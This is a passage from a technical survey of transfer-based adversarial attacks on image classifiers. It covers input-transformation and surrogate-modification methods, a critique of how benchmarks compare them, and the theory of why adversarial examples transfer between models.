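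The blur helps most against defended models. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it raised MI-FGSM's success rate on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from 9.5% to 25.8%. The researchers chose the kernel's shape and size by testing several options on the defences they were attacking.

### Scaling, mixing and shuffling

In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) use input transformations as a substitute for an ensemble of models. If a transformation T leaves the loss of a model f nearly unchanged, then f′(x) = f(T(x)) is in effect a new model that the attacker gets without training. They call this model augmentation.

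Their scale-invariant method, SIM, averages the gradients of five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. "Scale" here means brightness, not size. The method is based on a test of 1,000 images on four networks, in which the average loss hardly changed for scale factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy's factor, 0.0625, is below that range. Lin and colleagues say it is unclear why networks have this property.

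In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) borrowed mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels and often helps networks generalise. When they used it directly in an attack, success on the surrogate, Inception v3, fell from 100% to 71.8%, while transfer to Inception v4 rose only from 43.6% to 44.2%. They suggested that the second image contributed too much to the gradient and that its label pulled the attack towards a different goal.

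Admix therefore keeps the original label and adds the second image at only a fifth of its strength. It averages the gradient over three such mixed images, each at SIM's five brightness levels, for 15 gradients per step. It fooled Inception v4 82.6% of the time and still fooled the surrogate every time.

*Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* (2023) gives a different explanation, that Admix steers examples towards places where the decision boundaries of other classes meet. On this account, keeping the second image faint makes the gradient more accurate but reduces transfer because it weakens the steering.

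Wang, He and colleagues (2023) also got the idea for block shuffle and rotation (BSR) from heatmaps, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*. They found that adversarial examples from earlier transformation attacks produced different heatmaps on the surrogate and the target. An ensemble would average over such differences, but they wanted to use only one surrogate. They cut the image into a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, shuffle the blocks, rotate each by up to 24 degrees and average the gradients of 20 such images. The rearrangement changes which parts of the image most influence the surrogate's prediction, although Inception v3 still classifies about 87% of the rearranged images correctly.

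### Changing the surrogate

In a residual network, or ResNet, each block passes its input through a few layers, called the residual module, and adds the result to the original input. The path that takes the input around the module unchanged is called a skip connection. If z is the input to a block and f is its module, the block outputs z + f(z), and its derivative is 1 + ∂f/∂z, where the 1 comes from the skip connection.

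Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, tested which route gives the more useful gradient. They crafted examples on a ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG-19. When the gradient bypassed the last two modules, success rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. Their skip gradient method, SGM, applies this more gently by multiplying the module's part of every derivative by a decay factor γ:

$$1 + \gamma \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

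Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives together, so the reductions accumulate. With γ = 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through three modules in a row shrinks to an eighth of its size. Attacks that use this altered gradient usually transfer better than attacks that use the true gradient of the surrogate's loss. Against Inception v3, SGM raised the success rate from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, but only from 23.2% to 28.9% with ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections preserve low-level features and expose information that transfers well.

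*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also changes only the backward pass. Its method, LinBP, targets ReLU, the function in most image networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU normally blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. LinBP runs the image through the network as usual but computes the gradient as if no ReLU were there. The idea came from Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly. The attacker can restrict the change to the later layers, as *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) explains.

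LinBP's success doesn't confirm that hypothesis, because researchers have explained similar changes in other ways. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues describe a later attack, BPA, that replaces ReLU's derivative with the derivative of a smooth function. Its rationale is that ReLU cuts off part of the gradient and so weakens the gradient's connection to the loss.

An attacker can also train the surrogate differently, for example by stopping early, which is a standard way to prevent overfitting. Another option is adversarial training with very small perturbations, which is meant to make the network rely less on faint patterns that other networks ignore. More robustness doesn't always help the attacker. In the contest tests in the previous section, attacks made on four adversarially trained surrogates together transferred less well to an ordinary network than attacks made on one ordinary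 surrogate.

A robust surrogate can also change which techniques work. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DIM's random resizing and padding, generally thought to help with any surrogate, weaken the attack when the surrogate is robust, mostly because of the resizing.

### Attacking intermediate features

Cross-entropy depends only on the surrogate's final output, which may reflect decisions that other networks make differently. Feature attacks aim at an earlier layer instead. The intermediate level attack, ILA, starts from a finished adversarial example and adjusts it to increase the difference between its features and those of the original image at a chosen layer. The feature importance-aware attack, FIA, also decides which features to attack:

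1. Hide random parts of the image and compute the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to the features at the chosen layer.
2. Repeat this with many different masks and average the gradients. The average serves as a weight for each feature.
3. Change the image to make the weighted sum of its features as small as possible.

Features that matter consistently across masks get larger weights than those that matter under only a few. The weighting is meant to disrupt features of the object itself, which other networks are more likely to use too. According to Wang and colleagues, much of the later work on feature attacks consists of finding better weights.

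This approach fits earlier results from Sun and colleagues and from Inkawhich and colleagues, whose attacks on intermediate layers transferred better than attacks on the final output. But the attacker has to choose a layer and can't check which one works best against the target without queries.

### Looking for flat maxima

Many researchers believe that a trained network generalises better if its loss stays low when its parameters change slightly. Attacks can apply the same idea by looking for an image whose loss stays high when its pixels change slightly. RAP uses the max-min objective given in the section on momentum to search for such an image. MEF also considers the worst nearby points, which it finds by sampling, and it reuses gradients to save computation.

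PGN penalises steep slopes instead. In its simplest form, the objective of such an attack is

$$\max_{x^*} \; J(x^*, y) - \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_x J(x^*, y) \big\|_2$$

where x* must stay within the perturbation limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To follow the gradient of this objective exactly, the attacker needs the second derivatives of the loss. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, these form a matrix with more than 22 billion entries.

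The attacker can avoid this matrix by comparing two gradients. Let g be the gradient at the current image and g′ the gradient at a point a short distance r away, in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The gradient of the penalised objective is then approximately

$$(1 - \delta) \, g + \delta \, g', \qquad \delta = \lambda / r$$

When λ is no larger than r, the attacker follows a weighted average of two nearby gradients. Variance tuning also averages gradients from around the image, although it was presented as a correction to the gradient. The two approaches do similar calculations, so the success of either one can't show which explanation is right.

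### A recent example: Season

Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, address the poor transfer of attacks from convolutional networks to vision transformers. Earlier research suggested that convolutional networks rely heavily on local texture, and transformers more on overall shape. Wang, Gao and Xu measured the ratio of high-frequency energy, which corresponds to fine detail, to low-frequency energy in each network's gradient. It was 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, a transformer. They concluded that an attack on a convolutional surrogate puts too much of its perturbation into texture.

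Season takes the gradient from an existing attack and replaces the usual momentum step:

1. It blurs the gradient to get a low-frequency part, meant to capture shape. What remains is the high-frequency part, meant to capture texture.
2. It finds the 15% of pixels to which the surrogate's loss on the original image is least sensitive, and treats them as background. Everywhere else, it multiplies the high-frequency part by 0.7.
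3. It keeps a separate momentum and a separate perturbation for each part.
4. It removes from the high-frequency perturbation δ_H any component that points along the low-frequency perturbation δ_L:

$$\hat{\delta}_H = \delta_H - \frac{\langle \delta_H, \delta_L \rangle}{\|\delta_L\|_2^2} \, \delta_L$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product. The formula makes the two perturbations perpendicular so that the texture changes don't interfere with the shape changes. Season then adds the two and clips the result to the limit. Its first step is the same kind of blur as TIM's, with a different justification.

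The main test used 5,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 16/255. These are the average success rates on eight targets, including convolutional networks and transformers:

| Base attack | Alone | With Season | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 63.7% | 67.8% | 4.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 67.7% | 69.1% | 1.4 |
| PI-FGSM | 65.5% | 68.7% | 3.3 |
| Variance tuning | 74.5% | 82.8% | 8.4 |
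| DIM | 82.9% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
| TIM | 53.5% | 69.0% | 15.5 |
| SIM | 58.6% | 74.6% | 16.0 |
| Admix | 73.2% | 76.9% | 3.7 |

The average gain is 6.6 points, or 3.6 excluding TIM and SIM. Those two base attacks did worse than plain MI-FGSM, which is odd because they usually run on top of it. If they ran without momentum here, some of their gain probably comes from the momentum that Season adds. In another test with five surrogates and two perturbation limits, Season changed the results of MI-FGSM and DIM by between −0.6 and +3.6 points.

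Wang, Gao and Xu also tested the components separately with MI-FGSM on three targets. Average success was 53.0% without Season, 54.8% with only the split into two parts, and 56.8% with all the components. Adding the background weighting to the version with the split and the perpendicular step lowered success on the transformer from 36.1% to 35.1%, even though the weighting was meant to protect the shapes that transformers rely on. It also raised success on a convolutional network from 91.4% to 93.2%.

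### What the overfitting analogy predicts

Most of these techniques have a counterpart in neural network training. DIM, SIM and Admix resemble data augmentation, early stopping is a standard training technique, and seeking flat maxima mirrors seeking flat minima. Lin and colleagues explicitly start from the analogy between transfer and generalisation.

If the analogy holds, many unrelated changes should help, as long as they stop the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. Many do, but the analogy rules out so little that this is weak evidence for it. Researchers also can't use it to predict which changes will work. Mixup helps networks generalise but barely helped attacks until researchers changed it. Random resizing helps attacks that use ordinary surrogates but hurts those that use robust ones. Even for SGM, TIM and BSR, which came from observations about networks, researchers needed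 experiments to find good settings.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) argues that twelve methods all reduce the interactions within a perturbation, which are roughly the extra effects of changing pixels together instead of separately. For LinBP, however, the proof covers a simplified attack that takes infinitely many tiny steps and leaves out the sign function and the clipping.

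The analogy also doesn't predict the size of any gain. In the *Admix* experiments, adding faint images from other classes raised success on Inception v4 from SIM's 69.4% to 82.6%, but it also tripled the number of gradients per step. The analogy gives no way to tell how much of the 13-point gain came from the added images and how much from the extra computation.

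## How much do the tricks add under equal conditions?

The same attack can score very differently in two papers. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 16/255, MI-FGSM averaged 63.7% on the eight targets in *Season* but 34.3% on seven ordinary networks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The targets differ, and the surrogates' weights may differ too. Wang and colleagues warn that a widely used software library recently replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones. Because gains from separate papers are hard to compare, researchers have built benchmarks that run many attacks on the same images and models.

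### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most of the attacks. They tested the resulting adversarial examples on 13 models: four convolutional networks, including the surrogate, four vision transformers and five defences. Untargeted attacks took ten steps within a perturbation limit of 16/255. Techniques that need a base attack were combined with MI-FGSM, so DIM's score, for example, reflects the combined effect of momentum and random resizing.

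In this table, the first column of figures is the benchmark's own average. The other two average the same individual scores over fewer models.

| Attack | All 13 models | Without the surrogate | Seven undefended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| AI-FGTM | 36.3% | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 34.3% |
| DIM | 49.6% | 45.6% | 50.9% |
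| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% | 96.5% |

Momentum adds about 15 percentage points on the undefended targets, and random resizing adds another 17. The two leading attacks, MEF and OPS, are far ahead of both. MEF searches for flat regions of the loss, and OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and small disturbances of the image.

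Newer attacks don't always score higher. AI-FGTM replaces the sign function with a smoother one and takes its step sizes from the Adam optimiser, yet it scores below plain MI-FGSM. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers. That judgement is too harsh for some of the ten, which need much less computation. IE-FGSM averages 43.1% with two gradients per step, while VMI-FGSM uses about twenty.

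### What the averages include

Counting the surrogate, ResNet-50, as a target makes weak attacks look better. I-FGSM loses six points when it is left out, while OPS loses less than one. Counting the surrogate helps FGSM less than I-FGSM because FGSM fools it only 49.2% of the time, so FGSM's lead over I-FGSM grows from 2.6 points to 7.0 when the surrogate is excluded.

The benchmark also counts ordinary mistakes as successes. I-FGSM scores 39.7% against the adversarially trained model, far higher than against any of the undefended transformers, while MI-FGSM scores 40.6% and MEF 47.6%. The lowest score of any untargeted attack on the adversarially trained model is 38.4%, so the model probably misclassifies close to 38% of the photographs without any attack. If so, I-FGSM adds fewer than two points to that error rate, and MEF about ten.

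These mistakes add roughly the same amount to every attack's score, so they hardly affect the ranking. But they make the weakest attacks look much more effective than they are and the relative differences between attacks look smaller.

Ensemble attacks have a larger problem because four of the 13 models are surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weights are suboptimal, and that methods which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients do better. Their scores don't bear this out:

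| How the attack combines the models | All 13 models | Nine models outside the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |

Only AdaEA beats equal weights, and by less than half a point. CWA does much worse in the benchmark, where it ran for only ten steps, although it worked well as part of the 40-step attack in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*.

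The ensemble itself helps a great deal. On the same nine models, MI-FGSM averages 27.7% with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, so adding three more surrogates raises the average by about 24 points but requires four times as many gradients. More Bayesian Attack has the highest score in this category, 74.1% over all 13 models.

### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues kept the limit at 16/255 but allowed 300 steps. Most attacks still did far worse than in the untargeted test. These are averages over the seven undefended targets:

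| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% |

All four transform the image before computing the gradient. L2T learns which combination of transformations to use at each step, and DeCoWA warps the image elastically. OPS has the best untargeted score in the benchmark but the worst targeted score of the four. Its targeted average over all 13 models is 37.7%, raised by better results on the defences than on the undefended networks. BFA, which attacks intermediate features, falls from an overall average of 71.6% to 4.3%.

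Wang and colleagues write that attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform adapted untargeted ones, and they name Everywhere as the best transformation attack. Everywhere splits the image into small regions and tries to plant the chosen class in all of them. But it averages 41.3% overall, compared with 56.6% for L2T, which ties with it on two of the 13 models and beats it on the rest. The four transformation attacks designed for targeted use average 20.7%, and the five adapted ones average 31.9%.

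Including the surrogate inflates these averages even more, since a targeted attack often works on that model and almost nowhere else. The SU attack averages 10.8% overall but only 3.4% without ResNet-50, the surrogate.

The equal-weight ensemble is the most extreme case. It averages 26.2% overall but never exceeds 0.9% on any transformer or defence. Nearly all of its success comes from the four convolutional networks, which were probably its surrogates, as in the untargeted test. SVRE averages only 9.6% overall, but it does better on the other nine models, with an average of 3.9% against 0.3% for equal weights.

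These results are also much worse than the 11% to 46% that Liu and colleagues reached with four-model ensembles in 2016. But they allowed larger perturbations, and most of their targets were closely related to models in the ensemble, which isn't true of the benchmark's transformers.

### Equal steps, unequal work

The benchmark gives every untargeted attack ten steps, but a step can require one gradient computation or more than twenty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks do well but use more computation. They ask researchers to report how much, but give no gradient counts themselves.

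For several attacks, the usual settings are known. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024), for example, gives 20 sampled copies as the default for variance tuning, and VMI-FGSM also needs the gradient at the image itself. Set against the benchmark's scores, the counts look like this:

| Attack | Gradients per step | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 33.1% |
| DIM | 1 | 45.6% |
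| SIM | 5 | 43.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 50.9% |
| Admix | 15 | 53.0% |
| BSR | 20 | 71.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 48.8% |

Computing more gradients doesn't always improve transfer. DIM does slightly better than SIM with a fifth as many gradients, and BSR beats VMI-FGSM by 23 points with about the same number. MEF and OPS are missing from the table because Wang and colleagues don't say how many gradients they use. Both methods use many random samples, so they probably need many gradients, and the benchmark doesn't show how much of their lead they would keep if every method used the same number.

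Researchers can separate the effect of an attack's idea from the effect of its extra computation by giving a simpler attack the same number of gradients. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which presents the benchmark TA-Bench, does this for variance tuning and two other attacks that average many gradients per step.

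For each of the three attacks, Li and colleagues built a baseline that used the same kind of random change to the image and the same number of gradients per step, but left out the attack's own idea. For variance tuning, the baseline adds random noise to the image 20 times and averages the gradients. All three baselines transferred better than the corresponding attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that random changes and averaging may matter more than the mechanisms the attacks' developers proposed. This is unsurprising for variance tuning, which is already close to plain averaging.

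Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found the same problem among attacks that transform the image. Admix, SIM and variance tuning use several copies of the image per step, but their developers compared them with versions of DIM and TIM that used only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same number of copies, DIM, the oldest, outperformed all the later ones they tested. They judged only about half of the published transferability comparisons to be fair.

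The 2026 scores support the same conclusion. DEM, which is close to DIM with several differently resized copies of the image, averages 68.1% over all 13 models, against 49.6% for DIM, 47.9% for SIM and 56.6% for Admix. But six attacks that Zhao and colleagues didn't test, including BSR and L2T, score at least 71% in the benchmark. Some progress since DIM therefore seems real, although the amount of computation that several of these attacks need is unknown.

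### Comparing attacks by time

Suya and colleagues argue against holding even the number of steps equal, because an attacker wants the highest success rate within the time available and has no reason to stop at step 10 or 40. They ran targeted versions of 11 attacks with very different running times against a DenseNet-201, first for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of images.

At 100 steps, SMI-FGSM, which adds spatial momentum, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which is MI-FGSM with DIM's random resizing. Given equal time, MIDI-FGSM did better because it was nearly twice as fast and could take twice as many steps. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% in less time than Admix needed for 40 steps.

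Running time has drawbacks too, since it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Suya and colleagues chose it because the parts of an attack run at different relative speeds on different machines, which makes the work hard to count any other way. They accept that both kinds of measure have merits.

In longer runs, an attacker without queries also can't tell when the success rate is highest, whereas researchers can measure it. After its initial rise, MIDI-FGSM's success rate fluctuated between 70% and 80%. The surrogate is little help, because the attacks fooled it almost immediately, long before they reached their best results on the target. In an untargeted test against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, while the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end of the run.

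Zhao and colleagues likewise found that more steps can make momentum attacks transfer worse, and they recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* points out that the step size in I-FGSM and MI-FGSM depends on the planned number of steps. A 100-step attack stopped after ten steps has used at most a tenth of the perturbation limit, so getting the ten-step result for the plot requires a separate run with larger steps.

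### Weak baselines

A new technique can also look good because the attack it improves was poor. Suya and colleagues give an example from attacks that do use queries. ODS-RGF uses surrogates to choose which changes to try on the target, but its developers had compared it with the Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first made ordinary transfer examples, then ran the Square Attack only on the images whose examples had failed to transfer.

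| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF had halved the number of queries, but the improvised baseline needed less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. The low average also suggests that most of the images transferred without any queries.

Query-free attacks are usually compared with I-FGSM, a weak baseline. Li and colleagues replaced it with a stronger one by searching through combinations of earlier tricks. The best combination uses a look-ahead version of momentum. Before computing each gradient, it also adds noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads the image, and shifts it.

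TA-Bench avoids several problems of the 2026 benchmark. It uses ten networks of different designs, each serving in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other nine, so the surrogate never counts as a target. All ten classify each of the 5,000 photographs correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. The perturbation limit is 8/255, half the usual one, and each attack takes 100 steps.

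Under these conditions, I-FGSM left the targets with a mean accuracy of 91.58%, so it mostly failed. The combination reduced accuracy to 42.42%. Both attacks compute one gradient per step, so the 49-point improvement required no extra gradients. This is the best evidence in any of these evaluations that the tricks' gains in transfer don't come only from extra computation. I-FGSM is at a disadvantage, though, because it transfers worse as the number of steps grows.

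Li and colleagues then added other techniques to both baselines. These are the mean accuracies of the nine targets with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Technique added | To I-FGSM | To the combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| SGM (favours skip connections) | 72.56% | 31.97% |
| FIA (attacks important features) | 68.48% | 38.22% |
| NAA (a later feature attack) | 70.34% | 38.04% |
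| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| DRA (surrogate retrained to match its gradients to the data) | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| LGV (several copies of the surrogate) | 74.84% | 31.82% |
| More Bayesian Attack | 63.40% | 27.09% |

All seven techniques improve I-FGSM, most by a wide margin, but only three improve the combination, and the other four weaken it. RFA and DRA weaken the combination the most, although they were the two best additions to I-FGSM. The random resizing may partly explain RFA's poor result, since *The Scissors Effect* later reported that resizing weakens attacks on robust surrogates.

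Li and colleagues tuned each technique's settings on 500 separate images, but against the same target networks, which a real attacker couldn't do. They also tested the attacks on 15 networks not used in the tuning, and their conclusions stayed largely the same.

### Equal limits, unequal images

All these evaluations give every attack the same perturbation limit, but the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Zhao and colleagues used five other metrics to measure how visible the changes were. Almost every transfer attack produced more visible changes than their baseline, PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM. Some of the extra transfer may therefore come from altering the image more, which is also a possible explanation for momentum's success. None of the success rates in this section are adjusted for this.

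Small technical choices also affect the scores. Many researchers feed adversarial examples straight into the target, but a deployed classifier usually resizes and crops its input first. When Li and colleagues included this step, the targets' mean accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. They recommend saving each image in a standard format before testing it.

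### Which effects recur?

Randomly changing the image before computing each gradient helped in all three large evaluations, as did averaging over several such changes. Which changes work best depends on the rest of the attack. In TA-Bench, adding SIM's darker copies to the combination raised the targets' accuracy from 42.42% to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%, so both weakened the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that the images had by then changed too much to resemble real photographs.

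MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM at ten steps also recurs, but the differences between kinds of momentum don't. When Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced the kind that looks ahead along the last gradient, it beat MI-FGSM by 15.7 points on Inception v4. In TA-Bench's combination, the three kinds left the targets with accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. The random changes to the image may already provide most of the benefit of looking ahead.

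Variety among surrogates helped in both benchmarks that tested it. More Bayesian Attack had the highest score in its category in each, even though the benchmarks used different limits, numbers of steps and base attacks. DRA was less consistent. In the 2026 benchmark, which ran it on plain MI-FGSM, it scored 86.4%, the highest among attacks that modify the surrogate, but in TA-Bench it weakened the combination by 15 points.

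The choice of surrogate also matters. In Li and colleagues' tests with SGM and the combination, examples from a vision transformer left the convolutional targets with accuracies between 28% and 37%, while examples from a ResNet-50 left the transformers with 37% to 48%. Most attacks in the 2026 benchmark start from a ResNet-50, so their scores on transformers reflect the harder direction of transfer. This makes OPS's 90.6% on the transformer ViT more impressive, but neither of the 2023 evaluations covered OPS or MEF, so there is no second benchmark to check their lead against.

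## Why is there no guarantee that an attack will transfer?

Every attack described so far calculates its steps from surrogate models alone. With the same image, surrogates, settings and random choices, the attack produces the same adversarial example whatever the target model is. Whether the example works depends on the target's loss, which the formulas don't include.

No attack can guarantee success against every possible target, because for any example it produces, there could be a model that classifies that example correctly, such as a copy of the surrogate with a correction for that one image. A guarantee therefore has to assume something about the target, and it is useful to an attacker only if they can tell whether the assumption is true.

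### Two classifiers with no shared errors

An invented example shows that transfer can fail completely. Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂. One class is at (2, 0) and the other at (−2, 0). A classifier computes a score, the weighted sum of the two values, and predicts the first class if the score is positive. The surrogate has weights (3, 1) and the target has weights (1, −3), so both classify the data perfectly. The attacker wants to change the predicted label of (2, 0) and may alter each value by up to 1.6.

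| Point | Surrogate's score, 3x₁ + x₂ | Target's score, x₁ − 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the original | 6 | 2 |
| (0.4, −1.6), FGSM on the surrogate | −0.4 | 5.2 |
| (0.4, 1.6), FGSM on the target | 2.8 | −4.4 |

Both of the surrogate's weights are positive, so FGSM lowers both values by the full 1.6. This fools the surrogate but raises the target's score from 2 to 5.2, making the target more confident in the right answer. The target still isn't robust, because an attacker with access to its weights could fool it by changing each value by just over 0.5.

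Momentum doesn't help here because the gradient of the surrogate's loss points in the same direction everywhere. Every step has the same signs, so I-FGSM and MI-FGSM end at the same point as FGSM. Averaging gradients from nearby points doesn't change the direction either.

No attack within this limit can fool both models. An input that fools both must satisfy 3x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ − 3x₂ < 0. Multiplying the first inequality by three and adding the second gives 10x₁ < 0, so x₁ must be negative, but the attacker can lower x₁ only to 0.4. The two models share errors only at points closer to the other class, where a change of label may be correct.

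The two classifiers can differ this much because x₂ is always zero in the data, which therefore don't determine its weight. If both models had started training with zero weights, ordinary gradient descent would have left the weight on x₂ at zero in both, and they would have made the same errors. How often transfer fails in practice depends on how similar training makes the models.

### Why attacks often transfer anyway

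Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to models trained for the same task behaving in a similar, roughly linear way. On this view, as Wiyatno and colleagues summarise it, adversarial examples fill continuous regions along the FGSM direction rather than small, scattered pockets. The similarity matters more than the linearity, since both classifiers in the example above are exactly linear yet share no errors within the limit.

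In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how far two models' weaknesses overlap. They looked for mutually perpendicular directions that each raise the surrogate's loss enough to fool it. If the loss is linear and a step along the gradient needs only a fraction q of the allowed length to succeed, there can be up to 1/q² such directions, provided the input has that many dimensions. For example, if a fifth of the allowed length is enough, there can be up to 25.

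They tried this on two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with an L2 limit of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixel values by about 0.18. They found an average of 44 successful directions per image on the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the target. When they randomly combined the directions they had found, the resulting perturbations fooled the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2, but random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time.

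Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image can move in a given direction before logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network each change its label. For most pairs of models, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the nearer boundary. This held in adversarial directions, random directions and directions towards images of other classes.

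In one test between two neural networks, MNIST images had to move an average of 1.64 in the adversarial direction to fool the surrogate. The target's boundary was 0.32 away from the surrogate's, or 0.63 if the target was adversarially trained. Crossing both boundaries therefore took at most about 2.3 on average, well within the limit of 5. This explains why pushing an example past the surrogate's boundary helps so much. In the two-class example, by contrast, the target has no boundary in the direction of the attack, so pushing further only makes it more confident.

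An attack doesn't always transfer between two accurate models, even when both are vulnerable to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by building a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models. They also proved that a particular perturbation, which moves an image along the difference between the average images of the two classes, does transfer between some simple kinds of model under certain conditions on the data. Transfer therefore depends on the data and the models.

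Another explanation is that models rely on the same faint patterns. According to Wiyatno and colleagues' review, some researchers argue that classifiers which depend on weak features will all be vulnerable to changes in those features. The best-known version is from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who called these patterns non-robust features. They altered images slightly towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images well above chance, even though its training labels looked wrong to a person. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns useful for real classification, which would explain why separately trained networks learn them. This account also fits the two-class example, where x₂ carries no information about the class, so models need not respond to it in the same way.

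*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two measurable conditions: how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, and how large the target's gradient is. A linear approximation shows why both matter. If r is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss J_T changes by

$$J_T(x + r) - J_T(x) \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla J_T(x)\|_2 \, \cos\theta$$

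where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In the two-class example they are perpendicular, so cos θ = 0 and a step along the surrogate's gradient leaves the target's loss unchanged. The sign step makes things worse for the attacker because it changes x₂ as much as x₁, and the target has a large weight of the opposite sign on x₂.

An attack may still transfer when the models' gradients are almost perpendicular, as they were in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Two random directions among 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0026, so even a similarity of 0.05 would be about 19 times as large. At 0.05, a step would raise the target's loss by a twentieth as much as a white-box step of the same length. That may be enough, because transfer attacks usually change pixels by up to 16 levels, while white-box attacks can succeed with a change of about one.

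A more recent experiment supports the idea that transfer depends on what the models have in common. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks that change the input image with attacks that directly change a classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Both kinds worked against the model they were made on. The image attacks could transfer to other models, but the representation attacks transferred little or not at all, and optimising them on more models didn't seem to help. Changes at the first layer occasionally transferred to some extent, possibly because the models' representations have diverged less by that point.

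These attacks differ from feature attacks such as FIA, which alter the image itself. The paper also gives a bound under which strong transfer becomes exponentially less likely as the representation's dimension grows. Random directions show the same effect. In H dimensions, the chance that two of them have a cosine similarity of at least t is at most e^(−Ht²/2), which is about 1 in 28,000 for H = 2,048 and t = 0.1. Two networks receive the same pixels in the same order, but they need not arrange their internal numbers in the same way.

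### Guarantees about the surrogate

Some papers prove that momentum attacks converge, meaning that they approach the highest loss available on the surrogate, but this doesn't guarantee transfer. The proofs address a theoretical objection to the sign step. A sign step is the best single step if the loss is linear, but over many steps it can keep an attack from reaching the maximum even when the loss has a simple shape.

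For example, suppose the attacker wants to maximise the following loss, which is highest at (0, 0):

$$J(x) = -|x_1 - x_2| - 0.1\,|x_1 + x_2|$$

At (2, 1) the gradient is (−1.1, 0.9), so the sign step is (−1, +1). It lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 3. Every later step also leaves the sum unchanged as long as the two values differ, so the attack moves back and forth around (1.5, 1.5) and never approaches (0, 0). The gradient has a small component that would lower the sum, but taking the sign discards it.

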